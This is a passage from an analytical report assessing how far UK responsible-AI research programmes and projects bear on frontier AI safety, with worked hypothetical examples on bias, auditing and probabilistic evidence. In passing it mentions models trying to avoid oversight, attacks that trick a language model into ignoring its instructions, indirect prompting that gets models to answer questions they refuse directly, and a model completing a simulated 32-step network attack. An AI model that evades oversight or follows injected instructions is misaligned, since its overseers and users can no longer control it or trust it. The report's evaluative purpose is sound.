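while the second forbids any call from *p* to *p* + 60. If he falls after asking for quiet, the robot cannot obey both rules when *f* + 2 ≤ *p* + 60, which is the same as *f* ≤ *p* + 58. A fall at any point in the first 58 minutes therefore leaves the robot with no permitted action. If he falls later than that, it can wait for the hour to end and then phone in time.

A less obvious problem arises if he falls one minute *before* asking for quiet. The robot can obey both rules by phoning immediately, but if it waits the full 2 minutes the first rule allows, he will ask for quiet before it phones, and it can no longer obey both.

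Engineers who tested falls and quiet requests separately would miss both problems. Someone can instead write the rules in a formal language and use a program called a solver to search for a sequence of events in which no behaviour satisfies them all. If it finds one, the engineers can discuss that example with doctors, lawyers and the people who will live with the robot. They might decide that a fall cancels the request for quiet. The engineers then run the check again, since a new exception can cause a new conflict.

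Calinescu's team extended this kind of tool to cover disruptions, including changes in the surroundings, human mistakes and deliberate attacks. In the example, if the phone line is down, the robot cannot obey the first rule even when nobody has asked for quiet, so the designers need to add a fallback, such as sounding an alarm. The team also built a public collection of real cases with their rules, including DAISY, the emergency-department robot from the earlier programme.

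The same check could be useful for a language model agent. A company might tell its agent to delete a customer's data within 30 days of a request and also never to delete records under investigation. A solver would find that conflict before the agent ran into it. The case that the work transfers to agents is still weak, because the solver checks the rules and not the model, which can ignore even consistent rules. The work therefore helps most where a separate program enforces the rules.

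Responsible AI UK credits DOMINOS with a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering. The conference took place in April, two months after the international partnerships started, so the researchers must have done most of the prize-winning work before the grant. The award is good evidence that the method is sound, but it shows little about what the grant achieved.

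### Regulating AI in safety-critical systems

Of the 28 projects, "AI Regulation Assurance in Safety-Critical Systems" sounds the closest to frontier safety. Jennifer Williams at Southampton led it with partners at George Washington University and the Australian National University. They studied aerospace, maritime and communications technology, where a fault can kill people.

For each technology, the team set out to describe a scenario, identify the AI components in it and choose a way to measure safety. It then estimated the possible harms and their likelihood, and looked for gaps in the technology and the regulations.

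In a made-up example of such an analysis, a shipping company fits its vessels with cameras and software that detect small boats. The worrying scenario is fog, and the safety measure is the share of boats the software misses. Say the fleet meets 1,000 small boats in fog each year and the software misses 2% of them, or 20. If the crew spot nine out of ten of those, two boats a year go unnoticed. But sailors who trust the software may look less carefully. If they spot only half of the boats it misses, ten go unnoticed.

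Nobody has measured how well the software and the crew work together, which leaves a technical gap. There is also a regulatory gap, because the international collision rules require a proper look-out by sight and hearing but don't specify how good a camera must be to help provide one. A regulator could set a minimum detection rate in fog, or require drills in which the software's alerts are deliberately switched off.

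By late 2024 the team had sorted the gaps in each of its case studies and proposed ways to reduce the risks. The project still counts as other work, because its findings concern particular machines in particular industries and its method depends on knowing roughly how often a dangerous situation arises. Shipping companies can count encounters in fog, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often someone will try to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help or how often a model will try to avoid oversight. Looking for regulatory gaps would carry over to frontier models, but regulators were already doing that.

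### What the output figures show

By August 2025 the programme's researchers had reported 157 publications, 36 influences on policy, 103 collaborations and 432 engagement activities. The numbers come from Researchfish, the online system in which UKRI's grant-holders record their own results. By November 2026 the programme's website listed 345 publications, though it may not count them in the same way.

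These figures show that the researchers were active and that many of them talked to people outside universities, but not whether the work was good or would have happened anyway. A four-page workshop paper counts the same as a prize-winning one, and a result may be due more to an earlier grant, as with DOMINOS. The amount of further funding is also uncertain. The Researchfish total is £1.9 million, but Responsible AI UK estimates that it has secured at least £3 million.

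"Influence on policy" is the hardest figure to interpret, because the examples in the annual report vary so much in strength. Companies can already follow the AEGIS standard on imitated empathy. Karen Yeung's team at Birmingham persuaded the committees drafting Europe's AI standards to include protections for fundamental rights, which will matter only if they remain in the published versions. Five police forces were reviewing the AIPAS guidance, but none had yet adopted it. The project on robots in public places reported a citation in a policy document from its own partner, the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute.

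None of this is unusual for a programme halfway through its life, and universities everywhere report their work this way. Judging the programme's effect on safety would need a comparison rather than a count of outputs. For example, a study could check whether hospitals that used one of its toolkits had fewer AI errors than similar hospitals that did not.

### Contact with frontier safety

The programme's leaders have taken part in debates about frontier safety, though its research has mostly covered other topics. They helped found the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the Bletchley summit that brought in charities, companies and academics. They also gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. In May 2024 UKRI said the consortium was developing research to support the work of several bodies, including AISI.

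Responsible AI UK's most prominent link to frontier safety is through the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025. The report covers the risks of advanced AI and ways to manage them. Ramchurn was one of its senior advisers, but according to Responsible AI UK his role focused on sustainability. AI's energy and water use is a real problem, but not the kind of danger that frontier safety researchers study. His role is better evidence of the programme's standing than of any expertise in controlling powerful models.

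The consortium's leaders have openly preferred a broader idea of safety. Neff said in a statement from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which she directs, that AI safety was not just a future or a technical challenge, and that workers and employers needed help now. That position is defensible, and it helps explain the projects the consortium chose. In December 2025 Responsible AI UK published an article by Ananya Karanam of University College London, who concluded from a survey that AI researchers were not concerned about an existential threat from AI.

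By September 2026 some of the programme's leaders were writing directly about frontier testing, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its model Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, although comparable American organisations had it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that AISI had tested an earlier Mythos model in April and found it the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Aled Lloyd Owen, with contributions from Neff, Ramchurn and Wendy Hall, called the refusal the end of the road for mutual collaboration on assessing frontier AI. They were commenting on another organisation's tests, and none of the programme's 28 projects does comparable testing.

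### The programme in 2026

The consortium's newest research awards, made in January 2026, were 11 collaboration grants worth almost £200,000 in total, or about £18,000 each. They pay for travel and subsistence, according to *Collaboration Grant*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge. The four themes were AI sustainability, the costs and benefits of deploying AI, AI skills, and AI engineering.

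The projects are as varied as before. Responsible AI UK's *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants to support the UK’s Mission* (2026) describes one team evaluating software that listens to hospital appointments and writes the notes, one studying AI's effect on the gender pay gap, and another examining extremist images made with AI. The project nearest to frontier safety is Carsten Maple's at Warwick, whose partners include Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Its stated subject is how countries should govern AI, which could include frontier models, but the institute's involvement alone does not make it direct work on frontier safety.

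The consortium's priorities for 2026 follow the government's. It wants to support economic growth by helping researchers start companies and helping businesses adopt AI. In the health service, it plans to expand a network of more than 60 "AI champions" (staff who promote responsible use of AI where they work) and to run a pilot with a local health board. It also plans to keep working closely with the police and the defence sector, and to teach the public the skills they need to use AI.

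Its other priority, measuring and auditing how well AI systems perform, has the most potential for frontier safety because better measurement would help anyone testing for dangerous capabilities. But the consortium's stated reasons for this work are to get more value from AI and to make organisations better-informed buyers, so it is likely to concentrate on products that hospitals, companies and public bodies want to buy.

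It is not clear what will follow the programme. In the original call, UKRI set the grant to end on 31 March 2028. Responsible AI UK scheduled a webinar on its strategy for 18 June 2026, and six days later it announced a scheme giving its researchers credits for Amazon's cloud computing service. Its calendar includes a meeting of all its projects in January 2027 and an awards event in March 2027.

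## The three largest Responsible AI UK projects

According to UKRI, the three keystone projects, AdSoLve, PHAWM and PROBabLE Futures, shared £10.5 million almost equally. Northumbria University, which leads PROBabLE Futures, has put the project's grant at £4.2 million, but this is probably the full cost. UKRI usually pays 80% of the full cost, which here would be about £3.4 million, the figure on the project's website.

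### What the call asked for

The consortium published a first notice of the competition on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. The full rules followed on 30 November, and teams had to register by 15 December. The call, UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, offered up to £10 million for three to five grants of £2 million to £3.5 million each. The consortium chose three teams and gave each roughly the maximum, which used the whole budget.

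Every team had to combine technical and non-technical disciplines, and the consortium would not fund work that was "too focused on applied research". Teams also had to reserve 20% of their money and researchers' time for joint activities that the consortium would define later. The reserved money comes to about £2.1 million across the three grants. The list of possible partners covered Responsible AI UK itself, the other keystones, the new AI hubs, doctoral training centres and other UKRI investments in AI, but not AISI.

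The call's second theme, on reducing AI's harms, could have covered frontier safety, since it listed safety, security and misuse as areas with open questions. But it described safety as making sure a system works as intended, and one of the two main criteria was whether a project would help AI bring benefits to everyday life. The third theme, on regulation, acknowledged that the government had recently drawn attention to longer-term AI safety, but added that "short to medium term risks remain outstanding". A frontier safety team could reasonably have concluded that the consortium wanted other kinds of projects.

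### AdSoLve: language models in medicine and law

AdSoLve is short for Addressing Socio-technical Limitations of LLMs for Medical and Social Computing. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, leads it with colleagues at Nottingham, Sheffield and Warwick. She worries that people are adopting language models without thinking about the consequences. British judges, for instance, may already use them to summarise cases.

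According to its website, AdSoLve has two parts. The first is a benchmark, a set of tasks with agreed ways of scoring the answers, to measure how language models fail in real medical and legal settings. These failures include bias, leaks of private information, poor reasoning and answers that nobody can explain. The second is a set of technical remedies for the failures that the benchmark reveals. Queen Mary University of London's *Queen Mary project to tackle risks of ChatGPT-like systems* names Accenture, Bloomberg, Canon Medical, Microsoft and the NHS among the partners who are to help keep the benchmark realistic.

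One ability the team works on is temporal reasoning, or keeping track of when things happened. In a hypothetical test, a hospital letter records that a patient started a blood thinner in March, had a stomach bleed in May and stopped the drug two days after the bleed. The model has to answer whether the patient was taking the drug when the bleeding began. The testers write several hundred such letters, then a second version of each with the sentences reordered but the dates unchanged. A model that scores 95% on the first set and 70% on the second is relying on sentence order, which is a problem because real medical records are rarely in chronological order.

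Testing for bias needs a different design. Testers can take 200 patient descriptions and make two copies of each, identical except that one describes a man and the other a woman. If the model recommends a scan for 120 of the men and 100 of the women, the difference must come from the patient's sex or from randomness in the model's answers. Testers can run each description several times to distinguish between these causes.

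Much of the published work on law so far is preparatory. Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, several of them from the AdSoLve team, reviewed the literature on how researchers test language models on legal tasks. At a workshop for lawyers in July 2025, Liakata reported progress on evaluation metrics and temporal reasoning, according to AdSoLve's *Workshop Overview* (2025). She thought generative AI could save lawyers time on repetitive work such as drafting documents and reviewing contracts, but that the profession needed an evaluation framework designed for its own risks.

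In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) credits AdSoLve's toolkit with reducing demographic bias in diagnostic AI tools by 15% and increasing clinicians' confidence by 20%, after pilots in three NHS trusts. It also says the toolkit is being considered for national guidelines on buying AI for healthcare. The report cites no study for these figures and does not state how many patients and clinicians were involved, how bias was measured, or whether there was a comparison group.

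Without those details, the figures mean very little. In the scan example, a 15% reduction could shrink the gap from 20 patients to 17, which might be due to chance. If the researchers meant 15 percentage points, the effect would be far larger. It is also unclear how a toolkit for assessing language models reduced bias in "diagnostic AI tools", a phrase that usually also covers software for reading scans. The rise in confidence is even harder to interpret, because it is good only if the tools are accurate enough to justify it. A doctor who becomes more confident in a tool that is wrong as often as before will catch fewer of its mistakes.

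### PHAWM: audits by the people affected

AI auditors are usually specialists who tend to use technical measures. Soufan, McDonald and colleagues (2026), at Strathclyde and Glasgow, write that experts judge search engines by the relevance of their results, which reveals little about how users experience harm or whether they trust what they find. Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) is an attempt to involve users in audits. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow leads 31 researchers at seven universities, with 28 outside partners that include Microsoft, Nokia and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator.

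In a participatory audit, for example, a doctors' surgery might ask a group of patients, a nurse and an interpreter to examine the software it uses to decide which patients to invite for a diabetes check. They begin by listing what could go wrong. The interpreter suspects that the software overlooks patients who speak little English, because their records contain less information. The group therefore decides to study one event, in which a patient with diabetes receives no invitation.

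Next they choose a measure, the miss rate, which is the share of patients with diabetes whom the software left out. Before seeing any results, they also decide that no group's miss rate should be more than double another's.

The surgery then looks up 100 patients who turned out to have diabetes.

| Patients with diabetes | Number | Not invited | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 80 | 8 | 10% |
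| Need an interpreter | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| All | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The overall figure of 15% hides the problem that the interpreter suspected. The system fails the audit because 35% is more than double 10%. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but with only 20 patients, the group's true miss rate could be from about 15% to 59%. The surgery could start phoning these patients directly while it collects more data, and repeat the audit when the supplier updates the software.

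The project's own workshops were about designing such a process. RAi UK describes three-hour sessions on health with 17 people, including patients, teachers and parents. They discussed what information they would need about an AI system and how to define a measure of harm, and commented on mock-ups of the software. Another 96 people, who work in cultural heritage, took part in six workshops and two evaluation sessions, where they described how they work now and helped develop realistic situations to audit. Both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm", because an audit should also count an AI system's benefits.

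The team had released a first version of its software, with open code, by October 2025. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) announced its general release the following February. The researchers are also looking at whether such an audit could lead to a certificate that helps companies show they comply with new AI rules.

The workshops provide good evidence of what people want from an auditing tool, but no evidence that lay auditors find problems that specialists miss, which is the main reason for involving them. Researchers could test this by planting ten known faults in a system, giving it to several lay groups and several expert groups, and counting how many faults each group finds.

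Lay audits would also do little against frontier risks. A patient can easily recognise a missed invitation, but few lay people could tell whether a chatbot's advice on making a nerve agent would work, and showing them such advice would be unwise. The part of PHAWM that could help with frontier models is a technical method that two of its researchers developed.

### PRISM: asking a model indirectly

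A simple way to find a language model's political leanings is to give it a questionnaire, but many models now decline to answer on the grounds that an AI has no opinions. Leif Azzopardi and Yashar Moshfeghi at the University of Strathclyde asked for an essay instead.

In *PRISM*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2024) tested language models with their method, Preference Revelation through Indirect Stimulus Methodology (PRISM). They applied it to the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on two scales, from economic left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian. The researchers asked each model to write a short essay on every statement. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how strongly each essay agreed or disagreed with its statement, or marked it as neutral or a refusal. These ratings gave each model's default position. The researchers repeated the process eight times,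 telling the model to adopt a different extreme viewpoint each time, to see how far it would move from its default. The nine runs, across 21 models and 62 statements, produced 11,718 essays.

On average, models refused 13% of the direct questions but only 1% of the requests for essays. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi report that neutral answers also fell, from 9% to 6%, but their figures for the 21 individual models give an average of 10% for the essays. Using the 10% figure, the share of answers that took a side rose from about 78% to 89%. That is a worthwhile gain, though some of the refusals became neutral essays. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused 83% of the direct questions and 1% of the essays, but 52% of its essays were neutral.

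The second paper, *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025), appeared in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. It covered 27 models from eight companies and more than 17,000 essays, and used the extreme viewpoints to map each model's "Overton window", a political term for the range of opinions people consider acceptable. Most models leaned left and liberal by default. Few would argue for authoritarian positions or for positions both economically right-wing and socially liberal. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67.5% of the possible space, the most of any model, while Claude 2.1 covered 0.3%.

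The rating model agreed with the two researchers on 90.3% of a sample of 248 essays, which is good, but they were the only human judges. They sampled each essay only once, so they could not measure how much the windows vary from run to run. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have exactly the same default position, even though one has almost the smallest window possible and the other covers half the space. Missing or neutral answers seem a likelier explanation for this than a shared political outlook.

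Political bias is not one of the severe risks that frontier safety researchers study, but the method works with any list of statements that people can agree or disagree with. Researchers could replace the Political Compass with statements about human control, such as "an AI system should let its operators switch it off", and test the newest models. An essay is weak evidence of what a model would do when it can act, but the test would be cheap, since the 27-model study cost about $350 in fees for commercial models.

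PHAWM counts as transferable work because of PRISM. The participatory audits, which make up most of the project, would count as other work on their own.

### PROBabLE Futures: from the police to the court

Marion Oswald of Northumbria University, who also led a policing study for BRAID, runs PROBabLE Futures with five other universities. Her team's survey of the criminal justice system in England and Wales found 70 AI tools in use, on trial or under development, 27 of them already live. They include software that sorts calls to the police, drafts witness statements and recognises faces. According to Northumbria University's *PROBabLE Futures*, the main problem is that people misread the guesses such systems produce or lose sight of how uncertain they are.

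Hertfordshire police tried out a tool called ADA, which turns interviews into written witness statements. In one statement, it described a woman as having "average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) trace the consequences of such an invented detail through the legal system.

If nobody notices the extra detail, it may make a weak case look stronger. Prosecutors have to decide whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction, and they may charge someone they would otherwise have left alone. The defence lawyer sees the same statement and may advise the client to plead guilty, so an innocent person could be convicted. If the case goes to trial, the witness may say that she never saw the woman's hair. The defence can then use the contradiction to make an honest witness look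 unreliable, which could help to acquit a guilty person. Even if the police correct the statement, they should still list the faulty draft among their unused material, where the defence can find it and suggest that the witness changed her story.

Calder and colleagues identify 15 police tasks that language models could take on within five years and 17 risks of using the models, with 42 examples of how a case might suffer. Most of the examples are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't estimate how often they would happen. In one real example, from 2025, West Midlands Police relied partly on faulty intelligence when Maccabi Tel Aviv fans were banned from a match. The force's chief constable later said that an error about a West Ham match against Maccabi had come from Microsoft Copilot.

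Numbers can also go wrong as they are passed on. Suppose the police compare a doorbell camera picture of a burglar with 100,000 photographs of people they have arrested before. There is a 60% chance that the burglar is among them. If he is, the software flags him 95% of the time. It also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other people.

The search will flag about 10 innocent people on average. It will also flag the burglar with a probability of 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. The chance that any one flagged person is the burglar is therefore about

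0.57 / (0.57 + 10) ≈ 5%.

An analyst reads that the false-match rate is 0.01% and writes that the match is 99.99% certain. This mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the chance that the software would flag an innocent person with the chance that a flagged person is innocent. A language model then summarises the file for the next officer as "suspect identified by facial recognition", leaving out the number.

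The police arrest one of the flagged men and show him to a witness in a line-up. Suppose the witness would pick out the real burglar 80% of the time and an ordinary innocent man 8% of the time. Being picked would then multiply the odds of guilt by ten, raising the probability that he is guilty from 5% to 36%. But this man is in the line-up because a computer flagged him as looking like the burglar. If a witness would pick such an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the odds only double, and the probability rises to about 10%. The second piece of evidence largely repeats the first, although to the prosecutor they seem to confirm each other. Real investigators would also check where the man lives and whether he has an alibi, which could greatly raise or lower that probability.

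*The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*, by Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, also examines the risks when one automated system feeds another. It is based on interviews with police, lawyers, officials and suppliers. Courts offer some protection because a judge can exclude unreliable evidence. However, over 90% of criminal cases end in the magistrates' courts, which have no jury. Calder and colleagues point out that magistrates who exclude evidence have already seen it, and it may still influence them.

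Researchers can use mock trials to test how juries and magistrates respond to uncertain AI evidence. RAi UK credits PROBabLE Futures with the first international collation of such studies, but the annual report doesn't describe the studies' findings. PROBabLE Futures' *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Levesons Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) recommended mock trials before AI evidence becomes common and asked the government to consider new rules of evidence.

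The PROBabLE Futures team planned two mock jury trials and says it has held the first. It consulted experts from policing, law, psychology, linguistics and the AI industry while designing them. RAi UK reports that the experts most often concluded that the AI was rarely the real problem, although the team had expected the hardest questions to be about the algorithms. Two trials can show where lawyers and jurors get confused, but measuring the effect on verdicts would take many more jurors, half of them told that the software "identified" the defendant and half told that he was one of about ten people it flagged.

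PROBabLE Futures counts as other work, though some of its concerns apply to frontier models. Errors that build up between connected systems could also affect teams of AI agents, and Calder and colleagues discuss attacks that trick a language model into ignoring its instructions. But the team took these attacks from existing research, and its own contribution is to analyse their consequences under the law of England and Wales.

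### Could AdSoLve's tests detect dangerous capabilities?

AdSoLve is the hardest of the three to classify. It studies large language models, including the kind of general-purpose system that AISI tests, but focuses on how they fail at useful tasks, whereas dangerous-capability tests are meant to show whether a model could do harmful ones.

| | Test for a hospital or court | Test for dangerous capabilities |
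|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the system do this job reliably? | Could someone do serious harm with it? |
| Worrying result | Mistakes | Success |
| How testers use the model | As ordinary staff would | With the best prompts, tools and many attempts |
| Useful comparison | Existing practice, and one group of patients with another | The same people working without the model |
| Publication | Usually open | Often partly secret |

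The most important difference is in how testers use the model. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues) describes evaluation as checking that a language model is fit for purpose and works well within police routines. Average performance under normal conditions is the right measure for that, but an attacker cares about the best answer. A 5% success rate would fail a hospital's test. If a model solves a difficult step in making a weapon at that rate, however, someone who makes 50 independent attempts and can recognise a good answer has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of getting at least one.

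Benchmarks of separate questions can also mislead in the other direction, by making a model look much more capable than it is. AISI's simulated attack on a computer network had 32 steps. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, and could not correct its mistakes, would finish all 32 about 19% of the time (0.95³²).

To turn AdSoLve's benchmark into a test for dangerous capabilities, the team would first have to replace the clinical and legal tasks with steps towards serious harm, and join some of them into longer tasks. It would have to try hard to get the best performance from each model, including by testing versions without the training that makes a model refuse. PRISM shows why, since researchers who had relied on direct questions would have learned very little about Claude 2.1. The team would also need to compare people who had the model with people who had only a search engine,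 because a model that repeats what is already easy to find adds little danger. It would also need to keep some questions secret, which would be in tension with the terms of the grant, under which keystone teams are expected to follow open-data guidelines.

A dangerous-capability test would need nearly as much reworking to be useful in a hospital. Testers would have to replace its expert prompts with prompts from tired doctors, score the typical answer instead of the best one, and check whether some patients get worse answers than others.

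Some of AdSoLve's methods could be useful for frontier safety even without the benchmark. A measure of whether a model tracks events correctly over a long document could help show how well an agent follows a long plan. The team also intends to work on aligning models with human preferences, a problem that frontier developers share. Shared terms can also mislead here. AdSoLve lists "situational awareness" among its aims, meaning the ability to follow a situation described in a text or conversation. Frontier safety researchers use the same phrase for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.

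AdSoLve therefore only just counts as transferable work. It isn't direct work, because its stated aim is to make language models fit for use in medicine and law. If it produced only a fixed set of medical and legal questions, it would count as other work, so the classification depends on methods the team has promised. The project runs until March 2028.

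## Bridging Responsible AI Divides, the arts and humanities programme

BRAID, AHRC's £15.9 million programme, is the smallest of the four. Its directors are Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with computers and data. Both are professors at the University of Edinburgh. They work with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, and with the BBC's research department.

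### Which divides, and why the humanities

Vallor and Luger gave their reasons for the programme in a 2023 launch essay, which the Institute of Historic Building Conservation reposted as *How the arts and humanities are crucial to responsible AI*. Some of the divides they describe are between academics, companies, regulators and the public. These groups use different vocabularies and have different incentives, so useful research on responsible AI often never reaches the people who build or buy AI systems.

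They worry more about a divide in education between technical skills and the study of history, culture and values. They see AI as a new form of social power, comparable to writing or the steam engine. Democratic societies expect power to be open, limited and accountable to the people it affects. Deciding how to hold AI to that standard is a moral and political problem, and the people who study such problems are often left out of the discussion.

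This is a good argument for involving people other than engineers, but it doesn't quite establish that those people should be humanities scholars. In a democracy, voters, parliaments and courts make power legitimate. Scholars can play a smaller but still useful role by helping them understand their options.

### What the £15.9 million pays for

AHRC announced £8.5 million for the programme in 2022 and another £7.6 million in February 2024. Together they total £16.1 million, and rounding can explain only part of the difference from £15.9 million.

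Official sources also give different end dates for the programme. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, updated in October 2026, calls BRAID a six-year programme but dates it from October 2022 to May 2029, a span of more than six and a half years. Design Informatics' *Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)*, from Luger's institute, gives an end date of 30 November 2028. Edinburgh College of Art's *BRAID Bridging Responsible AI Divides* still describes a three-year programme, probably because nobody updated it after the second award. UKRI's date is the most recent and may reflect an extension.

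| Part | Awards | Timing | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping studies | 10 | From February 2024 | £2m or £2.2m |
| First fellowships | 17 | Announced in 2024 | £2.4m |
| Fellowships with the British Academy | 7 | 12 months from March 2025 | £640,000, shared with DSIT |
| Demonstrators | 3 | Three years from January 2025 | £3.5m |
| UK–US projects | 7 | Up to two years from 2025 | Up to £120,000 each from AHRC |
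| Commissioned artworks | 7 | Exhibited in August 2025 | No figure given |

UKRI put the funding for the scoping studies at £2 million when it announced them and now puts it at £2.2 million, so the first figure may have been rounded. It describes them as six-month projects, but some took longer. FRAIM, a University of Sheffield study of how organisations turn AI policies into daily practice, ran from February to December 2024. Its researchers say it informed the AI policies of the British Library and Sheffield City Council.

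The first 17 fellows each worked with an outside organisation. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* lists partners such as Adobe and the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew, and subjects such as AI-generated sound, copyright and novel writing. UKRI counted 25 fellowships by October 2026, but it is unclear whether that total includes the seven with the British Academy.

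The sums in the table total at most about £9.6 million. The rest of the programme's budget has to cover the Edinburgh team, any fellowships not in the table, the artworks, and public and policy events.

The rules of the later competitions left little room for technical work on frontier models. In UKRI's call *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators*, AHRC required at least 51% of each project to fall within its disciplines. One of the call's four themes mentioned threats to national and global security, but as problems that AI should help reduce. UKRI's *AHRC BRAID DOT*, the call for the American partnership, barred teams from developing new AI tools or algorithms. Humanities scholars could still have proposed studying how governments should regulate frontier models, because law and regulation was one of the partnership's three topics.

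### A police force's ethics committee

In 2019 the West Midlands police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the local force, set up a committee to advise on the force's data and AI projects. It was the first of its kind in British policing. Academics, police representatives and members of the public meet every three months to hear from the force's data scientists. They can recommend approving, changing or rejecting a project, but the chief constable or the commissioner makes the final decision.

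*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), one of the scoping studies, examined whether the committee's advice affects what the police build and how they use it. The researchers interviewed ten committee members, six police officers and data scientists, and ten people from community groups. They also read the committee's minutes and looked at some of the software.

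They found that the committee has influence, partly because the data scientists now anticipate its objections when they plan a project. Senior officers also said they had learned from the discussions. But members often did not hear what happened after they gave advice. There was no fixed rule for reviewing a tool again once officers were using it, so the committee could approve a predictive model without ever finding out whether it led the police to target the wrong people.

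The police also complained that the committee sometimes made recommendations without giving reasons, and some staff thought it went beyond its role. When members questioned whether the police should use drones at all, one interviewee objected that the chief constable had already made that decision. Many of the community representatives were unsure what the committee did, or worried that they knew too little about technology to contribute.

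Oswald and colleagues recommended that members learn more about how data scientists measure a model's performance. A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 people, 50 of whom will go on to commit serious violence. It flags 100 people, including 30 of those 50.

- Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people it classifies correctly, is 91%. A model that flagged nobody would score 95%.
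- Its sensitivity, the share of the 50 violent people it finds, is 60%.
- Its precision, the share of flagged people who turn out to be violent, is 30%.

A committee that heard only the first figure would think well of a model that is wrong about 70 of the 100 people it flags. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. An offer of help from a youth worker would do the 70 little harm, but repeated police searches could harm them a lot. A data scientist can calculate all three measures, but choosing between them requires judging which mistakes are worse.

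Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, and another researcher is a member. To limit bias, colleagues without ties to the committee chose the committee and police interviewees and analysed their answers. The findings about the committee's weaknesses are more convincing than the finding that it has influence, because the people involved had less reason to invent them. The community representatives came mostly from advocacy groups, so they may not speak for residents in general.

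The study recommended that the committee publish an annual report and consider changing its name. What appears to be the same committee has since produced the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, but this does not prove that the study caused either change.

### What creative workers say about generative AI

Another scoping study, CREAATIF, examined how generative AI is changing the pay, rights and working conditions of people in the creative industries. Researchers from Queen Mary University of London, the Alan Turing Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work ran it with four trade unions. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of three workshops with 52 freelancers and two online surveys with 283 respondents in total, all conducted in 2024.

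In the surveys, 68% said generative AI had reduced their job security, including 19% who said it had greatly reduced it. Among people in translation and language services, 86% reported a reduction. One translator was "no longer commissioned to produce work, but to review AI-generated content". However, 31% of respondents said AI had made them more productive.

These figures describe only the people who answered, and the true share across the creative industries could be much lower. The unions distributed the first survey, and three-quarters of all respondents were union members. People who have lost work to AI also have more reason to answer a survey about it. The researchers distributed the second survey more widely, so comparing the two sets of answers could show how much recruitment affected the results. Some of the groups were also tiny. Katell and colleagues report that 40% of cross-disciplinary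 workers felt more secure because of AI, but that group had only 11 people.

Respondents also had to judge whether AI was the cause, which is hard for a freelancer whose commissions have stopped coming. Other research the team cites gives some support. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, job posts on popular freelance platforms fell by 21% for writing and 17% for image creation.

The project's seven recommendations include payment for people whose work trains AI models, a "human made" label, and new legal protections for freelancers. CREAATIF's *Crafting Responsive Assessments of AI and Tech-Impacted Futures* refers to all 335 participants as freelance when it sets out these recommendations, but only 77% of those surveyed were self-employed.

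### A demonstrator on art and dance

The three demonstrators are BRAID's largest projects, and each is meant to test a responsible AI practice in a real setting. Royal Holloway leads one that is developing tools to help musicians find audiences and to support small music venues. Bath Spa University leads another on AI and the environment, including how to measure the damage AI does to it.

The third, at the University of Nottingham, asks how artists and museums can use AI responsibly when they create, preserve or restage artworks. As part of it, Goldsmiths researchers are working with disabled dancers who use virtual reality and motion capture, which turns a person's movements into data. Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects* explains that these technologies often assume a typical body. For instance, software designed for people with two arms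 and two legs may misread a dancer who uses a wheelchair or has lost a limb.

The researchers and dancers are making an interactive performance together and recording where the technology fails. They also want to develop ways to support dancers, including with the emotional strain of working with such tools. Another part of the project looks at how audiences respond when AI re-enacts recordings of past artworks, according to UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors*.

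The demonstrators run until early 2028 under the call. A performance made with a small group can reveal problems that the software's designers missed, but the team would need to test the software with many more people to learn how common those problems are.

### The fellow at AISI

BRAID's closest link to frontier safety is a fellowship worth £93,865.66. In 2024 the programme worked with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, to place researchers in government departments and regulators for a year. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* (2025) lists seven awards, one of which placed Jack Stilgoe of University College London at AISI to study the government's approach to AI safety.

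The advertised aim was to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI systems are and how they affect people. Suggested topics included risks to national security and ways to make society more resilient. According to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Scheme 2024-25, Route B*, the fellow might consider which AI risks were plausible over the next five to ten years, or how the public would trade safety against useful capabilities. Possible tasks included experiments on dangerous capabilities. The post was for two to four days a week at an institute that then had more than 30 technical staff.

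Stilgoe's fellowship counts as direct work because its stated aim was the safety of advanced AI, including severe risks. DSIT and AHRC jointly funded the seven fellowships, so BRAID itself probably contributed less than the full £94,000.

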